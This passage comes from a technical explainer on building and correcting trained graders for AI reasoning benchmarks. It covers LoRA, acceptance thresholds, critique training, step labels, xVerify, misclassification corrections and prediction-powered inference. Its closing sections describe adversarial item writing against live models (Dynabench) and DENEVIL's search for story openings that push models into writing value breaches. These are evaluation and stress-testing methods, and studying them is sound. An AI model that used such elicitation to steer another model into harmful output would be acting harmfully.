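If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is a small number that the developer chooses, and is unrelated to the score *r* above. The product *BA* is the same size as *W*, but takes only *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers to specify.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models of about 7 billion parameters, contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* used rank 16, which doubles the count to 131,072 for a matrix of this size.

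*B* normally starts as all zeros, so *BA* is also zero and the grader begins as an exact copy of the instruction-tuned model. Training fewer parameters limits the form the correction can take, but the limited form is often enough for a narrow job such as returning a verdict. Developers usually find a suitable rank by trying a few.

### Choosing the acceptance threshold

The developer sets a threshold to turn the grader's score, which is between 0 and 1, into a verdict. Suppose people have labelled ten reasoning chains, six as good and four as bad. The grader gives the good ones 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, and the bad ones 0.75, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10.

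| Accept at or above | Good chains accepted | Bad chains accepted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of all chains accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 83% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 100% | 30% |

With a higher threshold, the grader accepts fewer bad chains but rejects more good ones. Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the threshold, since it is 80% at both 0.3 and 0.5. Yet on a benchmark that reports the share of accepted chains, the same model would score 80% at 0.3 and 60% at 0.5.

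There is no inherent reason to set a grader's decision threshold at 0.5. Lightman and colleagues found that their best grader was slightly biased towards favourable labels, so when they used it to label data for smaller graders, they counted a step as wrong if the grader gave at least a 20% probability of it being wrong. They describe this threshold as arbitrary. A safer method is to choose the threshold using labelled responses not used in training, then measure the error rates on another labelled set.

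### Training a grader that writes critiques

Training a grader to write critiques requires example critiques as well as labels. Singh and colleagues describe three methods, each of which starts with responses whose verdicts are known.

| Recipe | Training data | What it does with a teacher's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | An input and a critique with the right verdict | Trains the grader to reproduce them |
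| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | An input, a critique with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict | Makes the right one more likely relative to the wrong one |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | An input and the known verdict | Does not need them |

For SFT and DPO, a teacher model writes critiques, each ending in a verdict, and the developer sorts them by whether the verdict is right. SFT discards the failures. DPO keeps them and uses this loss:

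*L* = −ln *σ*(*β* [ln(*π*(*y*⁺) / *π*₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(*π*(*y*⁻) / *π*₀(*y*⁻))])

Here *y*⁺ is the successful critique and *y*⁻ is the failed one. *π*(*y*⁺) is the probability that the grader would write *y*⁺, and *π*₀(*y*⁺) is the same probability for the model before DPO. The constant *β* controls how far the grader can move from its starting point. The loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, but uses changes in probability instead of scores. Some developers run SFT before DPO, or combine the two.

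In RL, the grader writes its own critiques and receives a reward when its verdict matches the label. This removes the need for a teacher, but it only works if the starting model is right often enough to earn some rewards.

All three recipes judge a critique by its verdict. When there are only two possible verdicts, a teacher that guesses is right half the time, so some critiques with bad reasons will be kept as good examples. RL can likewise reward a poor critique that happens to reach the correct verdict. Answer keys have the same problem when they are used to grade responses, because a response can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Anyone who plans to read the critiques, and not just count the verdicts, should check a sample of them for sound reasons.

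### Labels for single steps

Training a process reward model requires a label for each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and released them as PRM800K. Annotators marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but did not help, and negative otherwise. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. This took about as much work as judging whole solutions, because a person who rejects a solution without an answer to check against has to find a mistake anyway.

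The researchers tested the grader by having it pick one solution from many. On 500 problems with 1,860 solutions each, its picks were correct 78.2% of the time, beating both a grader of whole solutions and a majority vote over the final answers. On 234 questions from newer American exams, with 100 solutions each, its picks were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the whole-solution grader and 61.3% for voting. Because the two graders had different training data, the researchers repeated the comparison using smaller models and identical data, and the grader trained on step labels again did better.

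These tests are only indirect evidence about benchmarks, where a grader must give the right verdict on every response, including the mediocre ones. To pick a winner, it only has to rank one correct solution at the top.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with rollouts, which are continuations that a model writes from a given step to a final answer. If many continuations reach the correct answer, the step was probably a good one. With *N* continuations, the label can take two forms:

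- **Hard label:** 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0.
- **Soft label:** the share of the *N* continuations that reach it.

If three of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations and hard labels, which fit the verdict-word method. Their grader picked from 256 solutions by a Llama 2 model to each problem in the same 500-problem test set. It was right on 44.5% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for a whole-solution grader and 39.4% for voting. On easier school problems, its lead over the whole-solution grader was smaller, 93.2% against 91.8%.

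Hard labels often mark bad steps as good, because one successful continuation is enough. If a model recovers from a mistaken step in one continuation out of ten, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, so the step will more often than not get a good label. A stronger model recovers more often, so even more bad steps get good labels. Liu and colleagues point out that a rollout label estimates a step's value, meaning how likely it is to lead to the right answer, while a human label normally records whether the step is correct. The two can differ on the steps that matter most to a benchmark of reasoning.

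Rollouts also take a lot of computation. OmegaPRM reduces the number needed by using binary search to find the first mistake. It tests a step in the middle, then looks later if continuations from there still succeed and earlier if they don't. For a 16-step solution, this takes about four tests instead of 16. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), methods that organise the rollouts as a search tree had become the most effective way to produce step labels, especially for mathematics.

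All of these methods need a known final answer. Some newer ones do not:

- *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) labels steps with Z3 and Isabelle, programs that check logic and formal proofs.
- *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, another proof checker, to help train a grader for proofs written in ordinary language.
- *ScalePRM* (2025) has neither human labels nor known answers and relies on language models that check each solution step by step.

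Of these, only *ScalePRM*'s approach could apply to a case like Lucas's, because no proof checker can decide whether compassion implies a duty to help a patient die. Its labels would be a teacher model's opinions, and the low agreement on reasoning steps in *PRO-Step* is a reason to be cautious about them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes a similar difficulty with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks. It is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers estimate this from the task's outcome.

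### From step scores to one score

A benchmark usually needs one score for each response, so the developer has to combine the step scores. Suppose a grader scores a response's four steps at 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.90. The minimum is 0.30, the product is 0.23 and the last score is 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, the response passes only if the developer uses the last score.

Using the last step's score to grade the whole solution works when each score covers all the steps so far, as a rollout label is meant to do. It works badly when the grader judges each step separately, because the last step can follow correctly from an earlier mistake. It would also work badly with Lightman and colleagues' grader, which they trained only on steps up to the first mistake, so its scores after a mistake mean little.

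Scoring a chain by its minimum step score, as Wang and colleagues did, treats it as only as good as its weakest step. The product of the step scores is the probability that every step is correct, if errors are independent. The product penalises longer chains, since ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60 even though none of them looks doubtful. Lightman and colleagues tried both methods and found little difference (78.2% for the product and 77.6% for the minimum). But they compared solutions to the same problem, which probably differ less in length than responses to different items. A benchmark that used the product with a fixed threshold would fail some models for writing out more steps.

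### xVerify, a recent grader in full

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly every step of its grader's training. The grader is a verifier, meaning it only checks whether a response's final answer matches a reference answer. Rule-based programs often fail at this when the response is long or gives the answer in an unexpected form, such as "one hundred" for 100. Existing trained judges mostly return ratings, and Chen and colleagues argue that using a threshold to turn ratings into verdicts is unreliable when the model wasn't trained to give verdicts.

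The team had 19 models answer questions from 24 datasets, in Chinese and English, which produced 191,600 responses. The questions were multiple choice, mathematics, short answer or classification. Eight different prompts varied the form of the responses, for instance by asking for step-by-step reasoning or a set closing phrase. From this pool they sampled three sets, then added altered copies in which they renumbered the options, rewrote a mathematical answer in an equivalent form or rephrased the closing sentence.

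| Set | Examples, with altered copies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 43,204 | 15 models, 17 datasets |
| Test | 6,122 | The same 15 models and 17 datasets |
| Generalisation | 6,468 | All 19 models, 7 other datasets |

GPT-4o labelled every example twice, with two different prompts. Eight annotators checked the labels over three weeks. They checked everything in two of the sets, but in the training set they checked only the harder mathematics problems and the examples where GPT-4o's two labels differed. The two annotators with master's degrees handled difficult cases and disagreements.

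The team then trained 14 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They chose models from five families, partly because a judge may favour answers from its own family. They trained each model for one pass through the data using QLoRA with a rank of 8. QLoRA is a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights less precisely. The table compares some of these models with other graders.

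| Grader | Accuracy, test | Accuracy, generalisation | F1 on mathematics, test | F1 on mathematics, generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass (rules; multiple choice and mathematics only) | 79.64% | 78.18% | 79.25% | 47.22% |
| CompassJudger-1-32B (trained judge) | 91.69% | 92.04% | 84.11% | 72.05% |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 96.39% | 96.18% | 95.27% | 87.91% |
| GPT-4o (prompted, with written reasoning) | 96.95% | 95.92% | 95.41% | 88.34% |
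| xVerify 0.5B | 96.85% | 95.53% | 93.74% | 80.00% |
| xVerify 3B (from Qwen 2.5) | 97.27% | 96.23% | 95.65% | 86.20% |
| xVerify 7B | 97.50% | 96.37% | 95.94% | 87.86% |
| xVerify 14B (from Qwen 2.5) | 97.16% | 96.65% | 95.73% | 90.20% |
| xVerify 32B | 97.40% | 96.60% | 95.88% | 90.09% |

A trained 0.5B model came close to GPT-4o, which is good evidence that training can make up for size on a narrow task. The smaller model is also much cheaper to run. Grading the test set once with GPT-4o cost $13.09. Adding written reasoning raised the cost to $20.15 but barely changed the accuracy. Comparing two answers apparently requires less reasoning than the comparisons Jayarao and colleagues used.

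Finer claims rest on very small differences. On the generalisation set, the 3B model beat GPT-4o by about three examples out of 6,468. Chen and colleagues suggest that models above 7B did slightly worse on the test set because they overfitted, that is, learned quirks of the training data. But the 7B and 32B models are only about six examples apart on the test set, and the 32B model did better on the generalisation set, where overfitting ought to show most.

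The 0.5B model was also weaker on hard mathematics, which its overall figures don't show. Its accuracy on mathematics in the generalisation set was 91.94%, but its F1 was 80.00%. Most responses to those problems were probably wrong, and a grader can be accurate on such data by rejecting nearly everything. One rule-based program had 79.83% accuracy and an F1 of 11.69%. The larger xVerify models had an F1 of about 90%.

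The generalisation set shares many sources with the training data. Fifteen of its 19 models also supplied training data. One of its seven datasets, MMLU-Redux, is a corrected selection from MMLU, which is among the training datasets, so some questions may appear in both. The drop of about one percentage point on this set is therefore weak evidence of how xVerify would cope with very different responses.

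xVerify had over 43,000 training examples and a question that people can nearly always settle by comparing two answers. AMAeval's annotators labelled 1,290 chains and often disagreed about them. The gap between 97% and 75% accuracy probably owes more to these differences than to the training method, which was much the same.

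## From the grader's verdicts to a benchmark score

A benchmark that uses a trained classifier usually reports the share of responses that the classifier accepts. This equals the share of responses that are good only if the classifier makes no mistakes, or if it happens to reject as many good responses as it accepts bad ones. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and the standard correction comes from their field.

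### How mistakes change a score

A grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) determine how its mistakes change a score. Let π be the true rate, meaning the share of a model's responses that are good (this π has nothing to do with the one in the DPO loss). The grader accepts a share Se of the good responses and, by mistake, a share 1 − Sp of the bad ones. The observed rate is therefore

*p* = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

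Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7, and a model writes 1,000 responses, of which 600 are good. The grader accepts 540 of the good responses and 120 of the 400 bad ones, so the model scores 66%. A better model writes 700 good responses out of 1,000. The grader accepts 630 of those and 90 of the 300 bad ones, so this model scores 72%. The benchmark ranks the two models correctly, but it shows a gap of six points when the true gap is ten.

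The measured difference between two models is the real difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, a quantity known as Youden's *J*. Here *J* is 0.6, so a real difference of ten points appears as six. If *J* is 0, the grader accepts bad responses as often as good ones, so all models get the same score.

The same grader can make one model's score too high and another's too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with the Se and Sp in this example, the observed rate is too high for models with a true rate below 75% and too low for models above it. A model with 20% good responses would score 42%, and one with 95% would score 87%.

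Differences in the grader's error rates between models can change their order, which shrinkage alone can't do. Suppose the better model writes tersely, and the grader, which was trained on longer chains, accepts only 75% of its good responses. That model gets 525 + 90 = 615 acceptances and scores 61.5%, while the weaker model still scores 66%, so a ten-point lead appears as a 4.5-point deficit. Any sensitivity below about 0.81 for the better model would reverse the ranking. Grading more responses wouldn't help, because the grader would make errors at the same rate.

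### Correcting the score

Anyone who knows Se and Sp can solve the equation for the true rate:

π = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave this correction. For the weaker model, the correction gives (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.6, the true rate.

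People have to estimate Se and Sp by labelling some responses that the grader has also graded, and small errors in these estimates can matter a lot. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In an earlier validation study that used a more reliable test for comparison, a similar rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 people without HIV. With these figures, the corrected estimate is 2.4%.

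That one false positive more than halved the estimate. If the validation study had found none, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%. With two, it would have been about −1%, which is impossible for a rate. Edwards and colleagues report a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

The correction also fails if Se and Sp are estimated on responses where the grader has different error rates. For the terse model, the shared values of 0.9 and 0.7 give (0.615 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 52.5%, which is further from the true 70% than the raw 61.5%. The correction widens the weaker model's false lead from 4.5 points to 7.5. Using the terse model's own sensitivity of 0.75 instead gives 0.315 / 0.45 = 70%.

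Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error. If a developer corrects model A's score with error rates measured on model B, the estimate is off by

[π<sub>A</sub> × (Se<sub>A</sub> − Se<sub>B</sub>) − (1 − π<sub>A</sub>) × (Sp<sub>A</sub> − Sp<sub>B</sub>)] / *J*<sub>B</sub>

For the terse model, this is 0.7 × (0.75 − 0.9) / 0.6 = −0.175, which is the 17.5-point gap between 70% and 52.5%. Because *J* is in the denominator, the same mismatch causes a larger error when the grader is poor.

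### Does one pair of error rates fit AMAeval?

AMAeval's classifier was 75% accurate on the deductive task, in which a model argues whether a consequence satisfies a precept. Accuracy doesn't determine Se and Sp separately, but the leaderboard scores limit what they can be. If Se and Sp are the same for every model, every score must lie between 1 − Sp, the score of a model whose chains are all bad, and Se, the score of a model whose chains are all good.

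The published rates run from 25.28% for Llama 3.2-1B to 98.07% for Gemma 3-12B, so Sp must be at least 0.747 and Se at least 0.981. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad chains, accuracy is the average of Sp and Se, so it should be at least 86%. It would be that low only if Llama 3.2-1B never wrote a good chain and Gemma 3-12B never wrote a bad one.

This minimum is at the top of the 60–86% range compatible with the reported 75% accuracy on 40 test chains. A classifier that was 86% accurate would get 30 or fewer of 40 chains right only about 4% of the time.

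If Se and Sp were both 0.75, the correction would put Gemma 3-12B's rate at (0.9807 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 146%, and 14 of the 18 models would be above 100%. Edwards and colleagues note that impossible results like these may mean the validation data don't carry over to the main study. For AMAeval, that would mean the classifier's error rates on GPT-4o's chains differ from those on the 18 models' chains, and they probably do.

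Another possible explanation is that the test set contained mostly bad chains, in which case accuracy would be close to Sp and the minimum would fall towards 75%. The F1 figures make such an extreme imbalance unlikely. The 14B and 72B versions of the classifier both had an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 75%. If this is macro-F1, the two figures can be equal only when a classifier is right about the same number of good and bad chains. Each group must then make up at least 37.5% of the test set, and the minimum accuracy is at least 83%. A classifier with that accuracy would get 30 or fewer out of 40 right about 11% of the time, so the conflict is weaker but remains.

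More seriously, the result depends on one model, Llama 3.2-1B. If the benchmark counts unreadable outputs as failures, a model can score below 1 − Sp even when the classifier's error rates never change. As one of the smallest models on the leaderboard, Llama 3.2-1B could easily produce such outputs. Without it, the lowest rate is 60.47%, Sp need only be 0.395, and the minimum accuracy on a balanced test set falls to 69%, which is consistent with the reported 75%. Inspecting Llama 3.2-1B's outputs would show how many of its failures are formatting errors.

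The abductive task shows no sign of a conflict. Its rates run from 37.16% to 80.35%, so the classifier would need to be at least 72% accurate on a balanced test set, and Galatolo and colleagues reported 75%. Passing this check does not show that the error rates are constant, because the terse model's 61.5% and the weaker model's 66% would also pass.

### Error bars for a corrected score

A benchmark score also varies by chance, because the items are a sample of those the developers could have written. The usual standard error for a raw rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *n* is the number of responses, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For the weaker model's 660 acceptances out of 1,000, the interval is about 63% to 69%, which excludes the true rate of 60%. More responses would narrow the interval but wouldn't move its center toward 60%.

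An interval for the corrected rate must also allow for the uncertainty in Se and Sp. If people have labelled *m*₁ good responses and *m*₀ bad ones, the squared standard error is approximately

SE² = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + π² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 100 labelled responses of each kind, the weaker model's corrected rate is 60% ± 9.7 points. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the labels, so even grading an unlimited number of new responses would shrink the interval only to ± 8.4 points.

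This formula relies on a normal approximation, and according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the interval that Rogan and Gladen built on it performs poorly. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds one success and one failure to the counts behind Se and Sp, which helps when the samples are small. They simulated it with an Se of 0.9, an Sp of 0.7, 1,000 graded responses and 200 labelled ones, using 10,000 runs at each of 21 true rates. Their interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few of the 21 rates.

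They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95–99% of random splits of the data. But the intervals were on average 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

If people have to label responses anyway, a developer might do better to ignore the grader and report the share of responses that people accepted. For the weaker model, labelling a random sample of 200 responses would give an interval of ± 6.8 points, narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than using the same number of labels directly. When Se and Sp are equal, their condition requires both to be at least about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half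 of the responses are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of human labels with a large set of machine predictions, without assuming anything about how good the predictions are. Applied to a benchmark, the method starts with the grader's average over all the responses and adds the average gap between the human and machine verdicts on an audit sample, a random set of the same model's responses that people have labelled:

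estimate = mean grader verdict + mean (human label − grader verdict)

Suppose the grader gives the terse model 61.5% on 1,000 responses, and people label 200 more that the developer picks at random. They find 140 good and 60 bad. The grader wrongly rejected 35 of the good ones, each a gap of +1, and wrongly accepted 18 of the bad ones, each a gap of −1. The average gap is (35 − 18) / 200 = 0.085, so the estimate is 61.5% + 8.5% = 70%. This method doesn't assume that the grader's error rates are the same for this model as for others.

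If *N* is the number of responses with only a machine verdict and *n* is the size of the audit sample, the standard error is

SE = √(variance of the verdicts / *N* + variance of the gaps / *n*)

In the example, the two variances are 0.237 and 0.258. The standard error is √(0.237/1,000 + 0.258/200) = 0.039, and the interval is 70% ± 7.7 points. That interval is wider than the ± 6.4 points from the 200 labels alone, because the grader is wrong so often that its verdicts add more noise than information.

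Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the grader a weight λ. For a pass rate, the new estimate is

estimate = mean human label + λ × (grader's mean on the *N* responses − grader's mean on the audit sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The weight that makes the interval narrowest depends on the data and is about 0.33 for the terse model. In large samples, the estimate with this weight is essentially never less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

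The table compares the methods for a model whose true rate is 70%, with 1,000 machine verdicts and 200 labelled responses. The first grader is the one from the example, and the second is much better.

| Method | Se 0.75, Sp 0.70 | Se 0.95, Sp 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 6.4 points | ± 6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, with this model's own error rates | ± 15.1 | ± 4.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 7.7 | ± 4.2 |
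| PPI++ | ± 5.9 | ± 3.7 |

Even PPI++ gains only half a point over the human labels with the poor grader, but with the good one it narrows the interval by about 40%. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take nearly three times as many. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when verdicts are pass or fail. Another advantage of PPI++ is that it works on graded scores, such as a number between 0 and 1, without a threshold.

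### Borrowing labels from another model

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled and unlabelled responses to come from the same distribution. A developer who measures the gap between the true and observed rates on one model's responses and uses it to correct another model's score can get a wrong answer, even if the grader's error rates are the same for both models. For the weaker model in the example, this gap is 60% − 66% = −6 points. A new model with a true rate of 90% would score 84% with the same grader. Adding that gap gives 78%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected score, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.84 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 90%.

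Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason. In their simulations, it remained unbiased when the labelled responses had a different true rate from the test responses, while prediction-powered inference became biased. But they assumed that Se and Sp stayed the same, which is not true for the terse model. When the labels come from another model, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs the grader's error rates to be similar on both models, and prediction-powered inference needs the average gap between the grader's verdicts and the correct labels to be similar.

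A developer should also keep the audit labels out of the grader's training data. A grader usually does better on its training examples than on new ones, so the measured gap would be too small, and so would the correction.

### A ranking reversal in real data

Fiedler tested these methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and could compare the estimates with each model's true accuracy from the answer key. Two prompted judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded responses by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct answer. The final answer letter was removed from each response before grading. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' errors and the rest as the test set.

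In biology, Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, but both judges ranked Qwen first by a wide margin. One of the judges, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The table shows estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
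| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, with twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

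Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates made the false lead about two to two and a half times as large. Using each model's own error rates removed the confident mistake but made the intervals too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ got the direction right, and three of its four intervals still missed the true value. With judges this poor, PPI++ depends mostly on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma 3's lead was probably larger than in the rest. All four intervals use the same split of the questions, so the three misses may come from one unlucky split.

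The judges may also be more accurate than these figures imply. Fiedler counts a judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with the answer key, but the judges were assessing the reasoning. If Gemma 3 picked the right letter for a bad reason, a judge would be correct to reject the response, but the rejection would still lower the judge's measured sensitivity. A benchmark of reasoning needs labels for the reasoning itself. Otherwise, the correction will move its scores towards those the answer key would give.

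Other subjects show that a correct ranking is weak evidence of correct scores. In law, Mistral Large scored Gemma 3 at 72.3% and Qwen at 69.8%, but their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. The estimated lead of 2.5 points was nearly right because the judge overrated both models by about 39 points. In mathematics, the models were practically tied, yet both judges put Qwen ahead by about four points, with intervals that excluded a tie. Neither judge's *J* differed significantly between the two models there, so failing to find a difference in error rates doesn't make it safe to use the same rates for both models.

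### What a leaderboard would have to report

Fiedler recommends that developers say whether their scores are raw or corrected, and whether the labels used for a correction came from every model or only some. He also asks them to report Se, Sp and *J* with intervals, and the difference in *J* between any models they compare. If *J* is low or differs clearly between models, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever estimate looks best.

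Confidence intervals should match the way the developers collected the data. When two models answer the same items, developers should calculate the difference between their scores item by item, since the same items may be hard for both. Fiedler uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and records how much the estimate varies. For AMAeval, a bootstrap should draw whole scenarios, because chains from the same scenario resemble one another.

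With 200 labels for each model, PPI++ would put the terse model ahead of the weaker one by 10 ± 8 points, assuming the two samples are independent. That would restore the right order but not measure the lead precisely. Labelling 200 chains for each of AMAeval's 18 models on both tasks would take 7,200 labels, more than five times the number of chains annotators labelled for the whole dataset. If a classifier's scores have to be corrected this way, it loses much of the advantage of grading new models without further human work.

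## New items, new models and retrained graders

Even carefully measured error rates for a grader can be out of date a year later, because the benchmark has new items, the models it tests write differently, or somebody has retrained or replaced the grader. Any of these changes can alter a score even when the models reason no better than before.

### Items written to beat the current model

Developers replace items when models get too good at the old ones or have seen them in training. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented a web platform on which people write new items to fool a model that answers them live. In its language inference task, for example, a writer sees a passage and a label such as "contradiction", and has to write a sentence that really contradicts the passage but that the model will label as something else. If the model gets it wrong, other people check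 that the label is right. The developers then train a stronger model, partly on the new items, and start another round.

The platform's main metric is the share of all items on which the model made an error that people confirmed. In 2021, after four rounds of each task, this was 33% of 170,294 items for language inference and 44% of 41,255 items for hate speech detection. Models of the time scored over 90% on older inference datasets but at most 50% on items from the second and third rounds.

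An error rate like this depends on the writers as well as the model, so it may fall from round to round because the model improved or because the writers ran out of ideas. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) separated these explanations over 20 rounds. Some workers wrote items against a model that the researchers kept updating, and others wrote against a model that never changed. Workers fooled the updated model less often over time, but the rate for the unchanged model stayed about the same, so the fall probably came from improvements in the model.

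Items chosen this way are also an unusual sample. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that they can overrepresent rare cases, and that writers may concentrate on a few weaknesses of one model. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge these risks and suggest having people write against several models at once, mixing in ordinary items, and testing every new model on every round so far. Even then, a high error rate shows that a model has weaknesses but is little evidence of how often they matter in ordinary use.

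Dynabench's first tasks had labels, so the platform could check immediately whether the model was wrong. Written reasoning has no such labels, and for tasks like this Kiela and colleagues suggest turning the item into a multiple-choice question or asking the writer whether the response is good enough. A developer could use a trained classifier instead, but then some of the apparent model failures that writers find will be the classifier's mistakes.

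### What further rounds can add

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether this process can keep producing better models. Their analysis makes generous assumptions. In each round, developers train a model whose error rate on the current data is at most ε. Writers then find everything the model gets wrong, and the developers make the next dataset by mixing the original data and each round's failures in equal parts. Every label is correct. The final system takes a majority vote of the models from all rounds.

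Under these assumptions, three rounds reduce the error from about ε to about ε², ignoring constant factors. Suppose ε is 5% and the original data match the real cases. Half of the second model's data consists of the first model's failures, so with an overall error rate of 5%, it can be wrong on at most 10% of them. Those failures make up at most 5% of all cases, so both models are wrong on at most 0.5% of all cases. By the same reasoning, the first and third models are both wrong on at most 0.75% of cases, and the second and third on at most 1.5%. The vote fails only where at least two models fail, so its error rate is at most the sum of these bounds, 2.75%.

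More rounds might not help. After 19 rounds, each round's failures are a twentieth of the data, so a model could get all of one round wrong and still have an error rate of 5%. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting, there are cases in which the vote's error stays at ε²/8 or above. This worst-case bound is only 0.03% when ε is 5%, so the theorem leaves room for a lot of progress in more favorable cases.

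To test whether progress stalls in practice, the researchers ran 100 simulations of the process on an image dataset and 50 on a dataset of sentence pairs. They gave more weight to the existing items that each new model got wrong, rather than collecting new ones. They had kept only items that an earlier model got right, so an error rate of zero was possible, but the vote's error levelled off above zero on both datasets. A more complicated design repeats the three-round process three times. This reduces the guaranteed error to about ε³ but takes nine rounds of human work.

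Wrong labels make things worse. Suppose 8% of a benchmark's yes-or-no items have random labels, and the model is right about all the others. It will disagree with about half of the random labels, so all its apparent failures will be on randomly labelled items, and the next dataset will contain more of these items. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the share of randomly labelled items is larger than ε, they soon make up a substantial part of the data. This is a serious problem for moral reasoning, because people often disagree about the right label. AMAeval's annotators agreed only moderately, so a benchmark that kept adding dilemmas its models had "failed" would collect many on which people disagree. Dynabench's second check would remove some of these, but not those on which the writer and the checkers happened to agree.

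In the theory, a benchmark is good if it leads to better models. A developer who only wants to measure models can ignore the limit on progress, but the concentration of wrong labels would still distort the scores.

### Searching for items with a classifier

A program can also write the items. *DENEVIL* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2023) searches for story openings that lead a model to write about somebody breaching a stated value, such as keeping children safe. The search starts from a short story that contains a breach and cuts it off just before the breach. A model continues the story several times, and a classifier scores how clearly each continuation breaches the value. The search then rewrites the opening to make the highest-scoring continuations more likely, and repeats the process a few times.

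The search, with ChatGPT as the writer, produced 2,397 openings for 522 principles, which cover the same five moral foundations as AMAeval. Duan and colleagues had 27 models continue each opening ten times and used a classifier to label which continuations were breaches. They argue that this tests a model's behavior, whereas a questionnaire tests only whether the model can identify the answer people approve of.

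On a test portion of the openings, the classifier classified about 70% of ChatGPT's continuations as breaches. The search had selected openings that lead to breaches, so this figure does not measure how often ChatGPT breaches values in ordinary use. Also, if a model continues a story about a drunk woman by having her drive, that is weak evidence about the model's own values.

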